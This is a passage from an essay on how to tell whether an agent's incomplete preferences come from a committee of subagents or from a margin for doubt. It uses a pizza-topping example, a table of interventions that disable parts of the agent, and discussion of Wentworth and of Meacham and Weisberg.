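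Disabling part of the agent and seeing which changes it then accepts would be more informative. The table compares three mechanisms that all have the preferences of {0, 1}. Each refuses all three changes before any part is disabled.

| Mechanism | Disabled part | Pepperoni to mushroom | Mushroom to pepperoni | Both toppings to mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members 0 and 1 | Member 1 | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
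| Members 0, 1/2 and 1 | Member 1 | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Member 1/2 with a margin for doubt | The margin | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

After the intervention, each mechanism gives a different set of answers. The redundant member 1/2 now affects the answers, because without member 1 it is the only one that objects to losing the pepperoni. Disabling only member 1/2 would not have changed any answers. So a part that seems to have no effect on an agent's choices may still have a goal, and an experimenter may have to disable several parts together to find it.

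A single intervention can still mislead us about whether the agent has a committee or a margin for doubt. Suppose the margin has two halves, one for changes favouring pepperoni and one for changes favouring mushrooms. Disabling only the second half gives the same preferences as disabling member 1 in the committee of three. We can distinguish the two cases with a second intervention. If the agent has a committee and we also disable member 1/2, only member 0 is left, and the agent agrees to remove the pepperoni from a pizza with both toppings. If the agent has a margin and we also disable its other half, the agent still refuses.

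Even a part with a separate veto may not be a subagent, because a simple rule that rejects any drop in the chance of mushrooms has the same effect as member 0. Wentworth expects to find optimisers in the brain, which is a stronger claim. An optimiser for mushrooms would look for new ways to get them when the usual ones failed, perhaps by steering the diner to another restaurant.

Meacham and Weisberg point out that beliefs and desires are connected to emotions such as anger and fear as well as to choices. A part of the diner that really wanted mushrooms might also affect what the diner notices, remembers or enjoys, which could reveal the part even when unanimity hides its vetoes. Traders in a market pass such tests easily, because they look for deals on their own, keep trading when others leave, and can be found without knowing anything about the market's preferences.
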